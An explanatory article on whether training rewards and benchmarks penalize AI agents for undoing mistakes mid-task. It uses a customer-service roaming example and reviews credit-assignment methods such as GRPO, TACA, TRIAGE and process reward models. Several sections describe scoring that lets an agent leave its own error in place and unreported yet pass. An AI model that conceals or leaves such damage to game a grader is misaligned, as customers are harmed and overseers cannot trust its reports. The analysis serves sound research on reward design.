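# Do reward and evaluation schemes penalize AI agents for revising their actions mid-task?

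## What revising an action means and when a scheme penalizes it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools or a software interface over many steps. An agent handling a customer's complaint, for example, might look up the account, read a record, change a setting, and use the result to choose its next action. Some of its actions will be mistakes. When the agent notices one, it can undo it, change course in some other way, or carry on. Which of these it tends to do depends partly on how its developers score its work.

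Developers score agents to train them and to measure their performance. In training by reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program assigns each attempt a number called the reward, and the training process updates the model to make high-reward behaviour more likely. To measure performance, developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each task. A benchmark score doesn't change the model, but it influences the people who build the next version. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, argues for evaluations partly because they give researchers metrics to optimize against.

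A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the model's text, its actions and everything it observed. Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. For example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A grader, usually code but sometimes another model or a person, scores the trajectory or the outcome. Final-state grading counts only the outcome, so two agents that leave the database in the same state get the same score however they got there. Other graders compare the agent's actions with a reference path, which is a recorded correct sequence of actions. An agent that strayed from the path and came back may not match it.

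Training rewards differ in a similar way. An outcome reward is one score for the final result of a trajectory. A process reward is a score for an individual step, and a process reward model (PRM) is a separate model that developers train to produce such scores. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical arrangement for language models as zero reward at every intermediate step and a single reward at the end. Developers may also subtract a step cost for each extra action or token, since long attempts waste computation. The survey lists several length penalties, from graduated deductions for overlong answers to zero reward for any answer past a fixed limit.

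Training usually updates a model based on the advantage, which is how much better than average a trajectory or step did. If a model's attempts at a task score 0.5 on average, an attempt that scores 0.7 has a positive advantage and the update makes its actions more likely, while an attempt that scores 0.3 has a negative advantage and its actions become less likely. In the textbook definition that Yang and colleagues give, an action's advantage is how well the agent can expect to do after taking it, minus how well it can expect to do on average from the same situation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, instead compares several whole attempts at one task and gives each attempt's advantage to all its tokens.

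### Revising a thought and revising an action

A revision is any change of course after a step, whether the agent undoes the step, repairs its effects or abandons a line of work. An agent can revise its reasoning or an action it has already taken. Suppose a model writes that a customer is calling about line 1, then rereads the account and writes that it is line 2. This corrects its reasoning and changes nothing else except to add some text. But if the model had already sent the command that changes line 1, writing "I meant line 2" would not undo the change.

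Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, formalize this difference. They split an agent's state into an epistemic part (its context, beliefs and gathered information) and a world part (the changes its actions have made outside). A program can always roll back the epistemic part by cutting the context off at an earlier point. Whether the world part can be rolled back depends on the action, and they sort actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file or querying a database, change nothing, so there is nothing to undo. (The label is slightly inaccurate, since setting a flag twice is also idempotent and does change something.) A reversible action has an exact inverse, as when an agent sets a flag and then unsets it. A compensable action has no inverse, but the agent can make up for it, for example by sending a correction after an email or cancelling a ticket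 for a fee. An irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of some data, can be neither reversed nor compensated for.

By these definitions, correcting a compensable action always has a cost, which a better planner or a larger model cannot remove. Zhai and colleagues had in mind a user who changes the request midway, but the same holds when an agent corrects its own error. They also treat tokens and time as sunk, because the agent cannot recover them whatever it does next. Revising text therefore also has a cost if a scheme penalizes each token, but it never requires repair.

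*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for undoing an action exactly. There must be a complete record of the earlier state. The agent must have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state, so deleting a message that people have read does not undo it. In the paper's experiments with text files, when someone else had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the agent's saved copy brought back the original bytes but erased the other person's legitimate work. A three-way merge undid the agent's edit and kept the other person's when the two were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

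An agent's context can also stop matching its environment after a repair. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), a study of agents that return to earlier states, points out that correcting the context does not undo what earlier actions changed, and that restoring the environment can leave outdated claims in the context. For example, an agent that has reversed a command still has the original confirmation in its history.

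Researchers use "backtracking" for returning to an earlier point, either in reasoning or in the environment, and continuing differently from there. The shared term makes it easy to apply findings about one to the other, but doing so requires care. A model that readily catches slips in a written proof can notice errors in text, but this doesn't show that it would look for the command that reverses a change to an account, or check what else the change affected.

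### A customer, two phone lines and four ways to go on

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which an agent works as a customer-service representative while a second language model plays the customer. One of its settings is a small telephone company with four customers and nine lines. Under company policy, when a customer is travelling, the agent must check whether roaming is enabled on the line and, if not, enable it at no cost. The command to enable roaming takes a customer number and a line number. One sample customer has three lines, so a single wrong line number can change the wrong line.

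Suppose a customer is abroad and has no mobile data. The account includes a travel line, in the phone the customer is carrying, and a home line, in a phone left behind. Roaming is off on both. In a clean run the agent takes six actions: it finds the account, reads the line records, enables roaming on the travel line, reads the record again to confirm, asks the customer to switch on data roaming in the phone's settings, and closes the conversation once data works. In the other three runs the agent first enables roaming on the home line.

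| Run | What the agent does | Actions | Roaming on travel line at the end | Roaming on home line at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes no error and finishes | 6 | On | Off |
| B | Makes the error, undoes it, finishes | 8 | On | Off |
| C | Makes the error, leaves it in place, finishes | 7 | On | On |
| D | Makes the error, then stops and reports it | 4 | Off | On |

Run B has two more actions than run A: the mistaken command and the command that reverses it. Run C omits the reversing command. The fourth action in run D is a message describing what went wrong.

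Nothing in the environment alerts the agent to the error. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), which restarted 12 models from saved points just after real agent errors, uses the same example, in which enabling roaming on the wrong line returns a success message. A tool crash is obvious, but to notice this error the agent has to compare the line it changed with the line the customer asked about.

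Recovery means correcting an error already made and still completing the task without further damage, and of the four runs only B qualifies. Dokme and colleagues apply a stricter standard to customer-service tasks, in which the agent must also tell the customer about the error, before or after fixing it. To meet that standard, run B need only mention the error in its closing message. They score correction, task success and disclosure separately, which distinguishes runs that a single pass-or-fail score would treat alike. An agent that switched roaming on the home line off again and then handed the unfinished request to a human would count as "correction only". Run D does not qualify even for that because roaming on the home line is still on, though the scoring records that the agent acknowledged the error.

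D is a poor choice because the agent could have fixed the problem, and the benchmark's policy allows transfers to a human only for requests outside the agent's scope. D would look better if no fix were possible. The environment's code made a fix impossible for 15 of the 129 errors in SecondChance.

Switching roaming off again is about as complete a reversal as an agent can make, because the line records show the earlier setting, the agent has the authority to restore it, and nobody has used the line in between. If a relative had taken the home phone abroad and gone online in the few minutes roaming was on, switching it off would not undo the usage and might cut off someone who had come to rely on the connection.

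### What "penalize" can mean

Someone who complains that a scheme penalizes run B may be making any of three complaints.

With the mildest penalty, B scores below A because of the mistake. Any scheme that deducts points for each step imposes this penalty. It is hard to object to, because run A was quicker and never exposed the home line to roaming. If clean and corrected runs always scored the same, the scheme would give an agent no reason to avoid errors it can reverse.

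Scoring B below C is more serious, because it rewards the agent for leaving its own damage in place. After sending the wrong command, the agent can no longer achieve run A and can only choose between B, C and D. How B and C rank depends on what the grader checks. In the telephone setting, Barres and colleagues decide success only by assertion functions, which test particular conditions in the final state, such as whether the customer's service is connected. A test of the travel line's connection would pass both B and C. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes a full database check, in which the final database must strictly match the expected one, so C would fail and B would pass.

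Graders do miss leftover damage in practice. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated personal apps, Dokme and colleagues found that 40 of 84 continuations that passed the task's own test had left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. The agents had not necessarily noticed the error, so the figure is evidence about the test but offers little evidence about their motives.

A test that ignores the home line also ranks the honest report last. Run D fails because the customer still has no data, while run C passes despite an unreported side effect.

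The remaining complaint applies only to training, where the undo itself can receive a negative signal even though it helped. Suppose the agent enables roaming on the home line, reverses it, and enables it on the travel line, but the attempt fails because the agent misses a phone setting that is blocking data. If training gives one advantage to the whole trajectory, the undo gets the same negative advantage as the oversight that caused the failure, and the update makes both less likely. The local comparison would have favored the undo because it improved the agent's prospects at that moment.

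*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), from Hong Kong Baptist University and two partner institutions, analyses this problem in a variant of GRPO. Training with this variant reinforces a successful tool call in a trajectory that ends correctly and discourages the same call in one that ends incorrectly. The same applies to attempts to recover from a failed call, including retries that execute successfully. The main analysis used mathematics problems, where a failed call to a code tool leaves nothing to undo, such as a change to a customer account, so it is evidence about retrying actions rather than undoing them. However, the method doesn't distinguish between the two when it assigns credit, so it would treat a command that switches off roaming in the same way.

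These complaints are independent. In a training set-up with a strict database check, no step cost and one advantage per trajectory, a successful B scores exactly as high as A and well above C, so the first two complaints have no basis. But an undo in a run that later fails for some other reason still gets a negative signal.

### When undoing pays

Whether B beats C comes down to a short calculation. Start just after the mistaken command. Let R be the reward for passing and c the step cost. Suppose the agent needs n more actions to finish if it leaves the error alone, and n + k if it undoes the error first. Write p_leave for the chance of passing after leaving the error in place, and p_undo for the chance after undoing it. The expected scores from that moment on are:

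- leaving: p_leave·R − n·c
- undoing: p_undo·R − (n + k)·c

The n·c terms cancel, as does the cost of everything the agent did before this point, including the mistake. Undoing therefore has the higher expected score exactly when

**(p_undo − p_leave)·R > k·c**

The left side is the expected reward from the repair, and the right side is the penalty for making it. In the roaming example, k is 1 because a single command reverses the error. With R = 1 and c = 0.05, undoing the error must raise the chance of passing by more than 0.05.

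The table below gives the scores of the four runs at those values, assuming each run ends as described and the grader checks either both lines or only the travel line.

| Run | Actions | Score if the grader checks both lines | Score if it checks only the travel line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 8 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 7 | −0.35 | 0.65 |
| D | 4 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The step cost is the same in both columns, but it discourages the undo only in the second. In the first column, B scores 0.10 less than A because of the mistake, but 0.95 more than C. In the second, C scores 0.05 more than B, a difference equal to the step cost of one command. If the grader never checks the home line, undoing cannot raise the chance of passing, so the left side of the inequality is zero and any positive step cost makes the undo a loss. The left side can even be negative, because an extra command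 is another chance for error. An agent that switched off the wrong line a second time would fail a test it was about to pass. With no step cost and a flawless undo, B and C tie in the second column, so the scheme neither discourages nor rewards the repair.

Many cases fall between the two columns. Suppose an agent trains on a mix of tasks, and only one in 25 includes a check that would catch the home line. If the agent would otherwise be certain to pass and can't tell which tasks have the check, leaving the error lowers its expected reward by 0.04. Fixing the error lowers the reward by 0.05, so the agent still earns more on average by leaving it. Even a step penalty that is small relative to the reward of 1 can therefore discourage revision when few tasks check for the error.

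A repair must improve the chance of passing in proportion to the number of actions it adds. At a penalty of 0.05 per action, an undo that takes three extra actions must add more than 0.15 to that chance. At 20 extra actions the penalty equals the entire reward, so no repair of that length can raise the expected score. Asking for consent also adds actions. Dokme and colleagues gave some agents a repair plan that told them to explain the error and ask before correcting it. Complete recoveries by GPT-6.1-sol, the strongest model they tested, took a median of 15 agent calls with the plan and 11 without it. At the same rate, those four extra calls would incur a penalty of 0.20, four times that of a silent one-command undo. The comparison is rough because the plan changed more than whether agents asked, but a per-action penalty does apply to asking for consent as well as to repair.

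A hard limit on length also affects the calculation. Anthropic's sample grading set-up for a refund conversation allows at most ten turns. If each action in the roaming example took one turn, all four runs would fit. Under a limit of seven, C would still finish but B would not. That puts p_undo at zero even with no step cost, so a limit can make repair worthless all at once, while a step cost does so gradually.

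Discounting gives a different rule. Instead of subtracting something for each action, a discounted scheme multiplies the final reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step that passes before it arrives. Leaving the error is then worth γⁿ·p_leave·R and undoing it γⁿ⁺ᵏ·p_undo·R, so undoing wins when

**p_undo > p_leave / γᵏ**

With γ = 0.95, one extra action and p_leave = 0.80, p_undo must exceed about 0.842. A developer can make repairs more attractive under a step cost by raising the reward R for passing, but under discounting the threshold does not depend on R. The required improvement also grows with p_leave. At p_leave = 0.20 an improvement of about 0.011 is enough, while at 0.95 or more even a repair that guaranteed success would not increase the expected discounted reward. Longer repairs need a higher p_undo. With p_leave at 0.80, a repair of four extra actions needs a p_undo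 of about 0.98, and five would need a probability above 1.

The effect of γ depends heavily on what counts as a step. In the standard formulation for language models each token is a step, so even a γ close to 1 can compound into a large discount over the length of a command. If the undo takes 50 tokens, γ = 0.999 per token has about the same effect as γ = 0.95 per action. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, so the discounted rule seldom applies in practice. The condition then reduces to p_undo > p_leave, and the pressure against undoing has to come from a step cost, a length limit, or a grader that never checks the home line.

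## Checking training that rewards only the final result

Under GRPO all the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so the credit an undo gets depends on how its own run and the other attempts in the group turn out. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, write the advantage of attempt i, with reward rᵢ, as

**Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)**

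where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the advantages depend only on how many attempts passed. For a group of eight they are:

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of a passing attempt | Advantage of a failing attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose four of eight attempts at the roaming task pass, including run B, which made the error and undid it. The mistaken command and the undo both get +1, so training reinforces both. If another attempt makes the same undo but fails because it missed a phone setting, the undo gets −1. If that attempt had been the only one of the eight to fail, its undo would get −2.65, while the same undo in a passing attempt would get +0.38.

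### Why the credit can still come out right

Misplaced credit in single runs is less damaging than it looks, because training averages over many runs. Suppose that after the mistaken command the model undoes it with probability q and otherwise leaves it. Let p_undo and p_leave be the chances of passing in each case, as before. In the simplest form of the method, the expected push on the log-odds of undoing is proportional to

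**q(1 − q)(p_undo − p_leave)**

The group's mean reward doesn't affect the comparison between undoing and leaving, because the formula subtracts it from both. Suppose the mean is 0.7, p_undo is 0.5 and p_leave is 0.2. Before division by the standard deviation, undoing gets an average credit of −0.2 and leaving gets −0.5. Both are negative because a run that has already gone wrong is less likely to pass than an average run. But training discourages undoing less than leaving, so undoing becomes more likely. By the same reasoning, even though run B reinforced the original mistake, the mistake becomes less likely as long as runs that contain it pass less often than runs that enable the right line first.

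The main defence of outcome rewards is that they favour any repair that raises the pass rate, without anyone having to judge individual steps. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that scores individual steps, yet it describes the final reward as "the only judgement guaranteed correct". That guarantee covers only what the final check tests. If the check doesn't cover the home line, averaging cannot detect any difference there.

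Averaging also fails if the model rarely tries the repair. When it tries the repair 1% of the time (q = 0.01), the push toward repairing is about 25 times weaker than at q = 0.5, and at q = 0 there is no push.

Repairs that the model does try can still be too rare to give a clear signal. Suppose undoing an error raises the pass rate from 0.45 to 0.55. For that difference to be two standard errors from zero, training needs about 200 runs that undo the error and 200 that leave it. If one run in ten makes the error and half of those undo it, this takes about 4,000 attempts, or 500 groups of eight. The attempts need not all come from one task, because a model can learn from similar errors on other tasks, but the credit for an uncommon repair will be mostly noise for a long time.

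Finally, a model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all get the same reward, since every advantage is zero. Zhu and colleagues found that such groups made up 59–64% of the training groups in their early runs on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The share can be higher on hard problems. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on olympiad-level mathematics, and at the start more than 80% of groups contained no correct attempt. Their model revised written reasoning rather than actions, but the advantage is calculated the same way.

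Developers can look for these problems in their training logs by checking how often the model undoes an error, how many groups have mixed results, and whether runs that undo an error pass more often than runs that leave it. The last comparison is only a rough guide, because a model may notice errors more easily on tasks it would have passed anyway.

### When failed runs contain more tool calls

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* describes a model that lost accuracy partway through training that rewarded only the final result. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to solve mathematics problems using Python code. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 38.95% at step 200, then fell to 26.64% by step 500, below the 35% of a reference model that did not use tools. The model called the tool about as often as before, but the share of calls that ran successfully dropped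 from 69% over the first 200 steps to 48% over the next 300.

The paper traces the decline to the credit tool calls receive. It studies a variant of GRPO that normalizes rewards by turn, where a turn is one model message containing reasoning, a tool call or an answer. The variant counts each run's reward once per turn, so a four-turn run weighs twice as much as a two-turn run in the mean and standard deviation.

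Take a correct run with 2 turns and 40 tool-call tokens, and an incorrect run with 4 turns and 160 tool-call tokens. Two of the six turns belong to the correct run, so the mean reward is 2/6 ≈ 0.33 and the standard deviation is about 0.47. The correct run's advantage is about +1.41 and the incorrect run's about −0.71. The total credit on tool-call tokens is

**40 × 1.414 − 160 × 0.707 ≈ −56.6**

The training objective divides this by N, the total number of tokens the model generated across both runs, which does not change the sign. So on balance, the update discourages the tool calls in these two runs.

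The paper's Proposition 3.1 gives the general rule for a group with both correct and incorrect runs:

**C_tool = (M·σ / N) · (m⁺ − m⁻)**

M is the total number of turns, σ is the standard deviation, and m⁺ and m⁻ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect runs. In the example, these averages are 20 and 40, and 6 × 0.4714 × (20 − 40) again gives −56.6 before the division by N. The sign depends only on which kind of run has more tool-call tokens per turn, so the total can be negative even when most runs are correct. With three copies of the correct run and one incorrect run, it falls further, to about −98. In the 3B model's training, incorrect runs had more tool-call tokens per turn in 468 of 500 batches.

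Ordinary GRPO would give the two runs advantages of +1 and −1, for a total of −120, so the total would be negative even without turn-level normalization.

The length of a run matters too, because the training objective averages over all tokens in a batch, which gives longer runs more weight. Suppose the correct run in the example has 200 tokens and the incorrect run has 2,000. The average tool credit per token would be about +0.11 if both runs had equal weight, but it is about −0.03 when they are weighted by length. The researchers calculated both figures for the same 500 batches. Length weighting turned positive tool credit negative in 368 of them (73.6%) and negative credit positive in only five, so the share of batches with negative tool credit rose from 8.2% to 80.8%.

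Weighting every run equally is itself a choice, however, because the basic policy-gradient formula sums over all the tokens in a run and so gives long runs more weight. A negative total also doesn't prove that training makes tool calls less likely. As with the undo above, calls made after an error can have negative credit on average and still become more likely relative to the alternatives. The falling execution rate and the results of correcting the credit are better evidence that the credit does harm.

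Each retry in an incorrect run adds to the negative credit because its tokens get a negative advantage. If 40 of the 160 tool-call tokens in the example belong to a retry that worked, that retry contributes −28.3 to the total. In an evaluation at step 500, the model called the tool again in the next turn after 89.4% of failed first calls and 11.9% of successful ones. Incorrect runs had higher retry rates than correct runs in all four models tested on mathematics, for example 61% against 36% for the 3B model. This doesn't show that retrying causes wrong answers, since a hard problem can lead to both.

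The paper's method, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), adds three remedies:

- Advantage Projection looks at the average advantage of all tool-call tokens in a group. If the average is negative, the method raises every tool-call token by the same amount to bring it to zero.
- Decision Contrast compares the average reward of runs that used a tool with that of runs that answered directly. It then shifts credit towards whichever choice did better on that problem.
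- Supervised Replay stores tool calls from runs that ended correctly and trains the model to reproduce them.

These remedies protect tool use in general more than repairs. In the two-run example, Advantage Projection adds 0.28 to each tool-call token. The successful retry in the incorrect run moves from −0.71 to −0.42, so training still discourages it. Decision Contrast does not compare undoing an error with leaving it. Supervised Replay selects runs by their final result, so if it stored run B, it would store the mistaken command along with the undo.

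TACA nonetheless improved results. Mean accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.6 to 4.6 points across four models, each with at most 7 billion parameters. With the smallest Qwen model, the score on a coding test rose from 41.98 to 53.70, and success on WebShop, a simulated online shop, rose from 56.8% to 67.2%. The researchers also removed one remedy at a time from that model's mathematics training. Its average of 33.24% fell by 2.97 points without Advantage Projection, 2.66 without Decision Contrast and 3.03 without Supervised Replay. They used a single training seed, so the differences between these drops are too small to rank the remedies. None of the results separates repairs from other tool calls.

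### Judging the role of each step

*TRIAGE* (2026) keeps GRPO's advantage and adds a correction for each action. During training, a second language model reads the task, the action and its result, and up to five steps before it and five after, but not the final result. It then classifies the action as decisive progress (completes a necessary part of the task), useful exploration (reveals relevant information), no progress (changes nothing and does no harm), or regression (damages the state or repeats an earlier action without yielding new information).

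Each role has a fixed constant c, and the action's credit becomes Aᵢ + λc. The researchers set λ to 0.2 for ALFWorld and WebShop. With advantages of +1 and −1, the credits are:

| Role | Constant c | Credit in a passing run | Credit in a failing run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | 1 | +1.20 | −0.80 |
| Useful exploration | 0.5 | +1.10 | −0.90 |
| No progress | −0.1 | +0.98 | −1.02 |
| Regression | −0.5 | +0.90 | −1.10 |

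The correction changes a step's credit by at most 0.2, which is too little to change any sign in the table. It also could not change a sign in a group of eight attempts with mixed results, where the smallest advantage is 0.38 in absolute value. A decisive step in a failing run could get positive credit only if fewer than one attempt in 26 passed. The method then whitens the credits by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. Whitening can change the sign of a credit near the average, but it preserves the order, so an error in a passing run still gets more credit than the best repair in a failing run.

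One of the paper's examples shows how small the effect is. An agent looking for a desk selected a Christmas kitchen mat, searched twice more, selected the mat again and eventually bought it. According to the paper, ordinary GRPO would teach the model to avoid searching again after a mistake, and *TRIAGE* would not. Human annotators labelled the two new searches as exploration. With an advantage of −1, that label raises their credit only to −0.90. The searches now rank above the wrong selections, which get −1.10, but training still discourages both.

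Even so, the method raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 79.6% to 87.5% on ALFWorld and from 70.1% to 77.2% on WebShop, averaged over ten training runs. The ablations suggest where the gain came from:

| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.6 | 70.1 |
| *TRIAGE* | 87.5 | 77.2 |
| Without the regression penalty | 81.4 | 73.1 |
| Without the exploration bonus | 85.8 | 75.5 |
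| One progress score in place of roles | 84.8 | 72.1 |
| A weaker judge | 76.8 | 65.4 |
| GRPO trained for twice as many steps | 83.7 | 73.4 |

Most of the benefit came from penalizing regressions, many of which occurred in runs that passed. In the sample the researchers audited, these regressions were mainly pointless repetitions. One agent examined the same fridge 15 times in a row and still completed its task. The results are therefore good evidence that role labels reduce wasted actions, but much weaker evidence that they encourage agents to reverse harmful ones.

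The last two rows of the table support the defence of outcome rewards. Doubling the length of ordinary GRPO training recovered about half of the gain without a judge. With the weaker judge, the same model with reasoning switched off, the method did worse than GRPO. That judge's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) for spotting regressions in passing runs was 29 out of 100, against 86 with reasoning on. The standard result is that training can subtract a quantity, called a baseline, without changing the expected update if that quantity does not depend on the action being scored. The paper compares its role labels to a baseline, but a role label does depend on the action, so the correction changes what the model learns on average, and a bad judge can change it for the worse. Learned step scores carry the same risk.

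The paper doesn't specify how the judge should label an action that restores an earlier state, so what follows is inference. Its instructions classify a refined search after a wrong choice as exploration, but a search changes nothing that needs restoring. A judge might label switching off roaming on the home line decisive progress, worth 0.2, if it treats leaving no mistaken changes on the account as part of the task. It might instead label the command a regression, with a penalty of 0.1, because the customer never asked for it and it seems to reverse earlier work. "No progress" fits the definition poorly because the account does change. Before training with such a judge, a developer could have people label a sample of undos and compare their labels with the judge's. Labels can also be too generous. If the judge labeled the mistake a regression and the undo decisive, the agent would gain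 0.1 overall for making a mistake and repairing it, which bonuses for correction must avoid.

### When every run fails

If all eight attempts fail, GRPO gives every action zero credit, so a good repair is neither encouraged nor discouraged. *TRIAGE* still gives some credit because its role correction remains when Aᵢ is zero. Before whitening, the undo would get between −0.1 and +0.2, depending only on the judge's label.

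The method in *My FAULT* gets its training signal from the model's own diagnosis. After each run, the model is given the result and lists its errors, with the type, step and an exact quotation for each. A program checks the quotations. The method estimates how harmful each type of error is by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task, then subtracts a penalty from the steps cited in the diagnosis. Suppose eight failed runs have 30 steps each, and each run has a penalty of 0.3 on one step. The average penalty per step is 0.01. In the part of the advantage that compares all steps in the group, a cited error gets −0.29 and every other step gets +0.01. In this example, an uncited undo gets slightly positive credit, as does any other uncited step, including one that continues without fixing the error.

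Zhu and colleagues found a usable signal in 95% of ALFWorld groups with this method, including all the groups in which every run failed, compared with 41% for GRPO. Starting from the same checkpoint, their method reached 91.0% success on ALFWorld and GRPO reached 71.6%, but GRPO did better on question answering with search (45.7% to 43.8%). In its diagnoses before reinforcement learning began, the model found 56% of the errors in a held-out sample and placed the main error within two steps of the right position 48% of the time. The method also penalizes returning to places the agent has already searched, so it might penalize a return the agent needed to fix a mistake.

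*PGPO* uses the other runs in the group instead. It gives each state a potential, which is the average final reward over all visits to it, discounted for the remaining steps. An action gains credit if it leads to a state with a higher potential. This works well for undoing because an undo returns the agent to a state from which other runs may have succeeded.

Suppose four of eight runs pass. Four of the eight make the roaming error, and two of those leave it and fail. The other two undo it, and one of them passes. With the paper's default weights and no discounting, undoing the error in the run that still fails gets about −0.33, and leaving it gets about −0.83. GRPO would give both −1. Among failed runs, *PGPO* thus penalizes undoing the error less than leaving it.

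The comparison depends on recognizing when two runs are in the same state. Zheng and colleagues do this by checking whether the text of the agent's latest observation is identical in both. That works in ALFWorld, where descriptions follow templates. In the telephone example, if the system returned the same success message whichever line the agent changed, the method would treat the right and wrong commands as leading to the same state.

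Zheng and colleagues trained two models with *PGPO*. The smaller one succeeded on 88.7% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 84.8% when trained with GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken from the same state. The larger one did slightly worse with *PGPO* than with GiGPO on those tasks. *PGPO* derives its potentials from final rewards, so when every run at a task fails, every potential is zero and the undo gets no more credit than the error, apart from any separate penalties for invalid actions. These are the tasks on which the method gives potential-based credit the most weight.

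## Checking step-by-step correctness labels

Developers can also score every step directly, using a process reward model (PRM) trained on labelled examples. A PRM can reward an agent for undoing a mistake, even in a run that later fails, if its training labels count the undo as a good step. Many published labels do not count it as one. They follow a convention from research on math problems, where a solution is a list of written steps and no step changes anything outside the text.

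### Why labelling stopped at the first error

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems. Annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning one that stated something incorrect or made the right solution unreachable "without undoing that step". The researchers then labelled every earlier step correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect. A step that undid the mistake was therefore labelled incorrect, even though the definition allowed for undoing it. Scoring only final answers gave about as many right answers as scoring steps, but more of the right answers it gave rested on faulty reasoning.

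*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) moved to harder problems and released PRM800K, which contains 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions. Annotators stopped at the first incorrect step for two reasons, neither of which implies that later steps are worthless. Stopping there kept the comparison with outcome feedback simple, since the only extra information in the step labels was the position of the first mistake. It also kept labeling costs down, because finding the first mistake takes about as much work as deciding whether a solution is right.

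Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of about 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.05, the score falls to about 0.04, and even a good correction later cannot raise it. They used the process reward model (PRM) only to choose among finished solutions, so the study did not train any model to avoid correcting itself.

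*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced human annotators with a program that judges a step by whether a model can continue from it to the known answer. Training on the resulting step rewards raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 77.9% to 84.1%.

### The assumption that an error is permanent

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, state the assumption behind first-error labels explicitly. Let y(t) be 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 if they do not. Then

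**y(t + 1) ≥ y(t)**

They call this error monotonicity. It is hard to dispute as a statement about a record, because a text that contains an error still contains it after more text is added. But it causes a problem when a developer uses y(t) to score step t itself. In run B of the roaming example, the third of eight actions is the mistaken command, so the last six actions all count as incorrect, including the undo. Run C, which leaves roaming on for the home line, has only five incorrect actions. If each incorrect action carries the same penalty, the agent gets a lower score for undoing its error.

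Recent work still follows this convention. *LeanPRM* (2026) checks written proofs by translating each step into the formal language Lean. In one of its examples, a solution tries the number 1 "as a first attempt", the attempt fails at step 4, and steps 4 and 5 both get the label "incorrect". *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) goes further with a formal definition under which any incorrect step makes the final answer wrong. If a slip is later corrected and the final answer is right, this definition does not count the slip as an incorrect step.

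Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build a similar assumption into the reward. They define a wrong state as one from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer, and h(t) as the probability that step t enters such a state when the earlier steps have not. The reward for the step is

**r(t) = log(1 − h(t))**

This reward is never above zero. A step with h = 0.8 gets −1.61, and even the best possible correction gets 0, so the correction cannot offset any of the loss. By the paper's definition, a mistake that the model can still fix is not a wrong state and should have a low h. Training also pushes h down for every step of a solution with the right answer, including any mistake the solution later corrects. The reward therefore either penalizes a fixable mistake permanently or does not penalize it at all, and it never rewards the fix.

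Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a later correction breaks their assumption, and they sketch an untested remedy. It represents the reasoning as a graph of claims, deletes the claims that the model has retracted, and scores each step by how much it changes the probability that the remaining graph contains an error. A correction would then score well. But when an agent retracts a claim, this would only remove it from the graph, and would not switch roaming off.

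### Labels for solutions that correct themselves

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested how existing PRMs handle self-correction in mathematics. They collected solutions that all reached the right answer, some without mistakes and others with mistakes that the model had corrected along the way. Three PRMs then judged whether each solution was correct. In a separate test on individual steps, the researchers measured what share of the steps each PRM accepted were correct (precision) and what share of the correct steps it accepted (recall).

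| PRM | Accuracy, error-free solutions | Accuracy, self-corrected solutions | Step precision | Step recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.35 |

All three PRMs did worse on self-corrected solutions, and the one trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels rejected nearly three-quarters of them. These accuracies don't show which step led to a rejection. A PRM could have wrongly marked down the correction, or rightly marked down the original mistake and then failed the whole solution for it. The Qwen model's accuracy may have dropped less because it missed many of the mistakes, not because it recognized the corrections. More than a third of the steps it accepted were incorrect.

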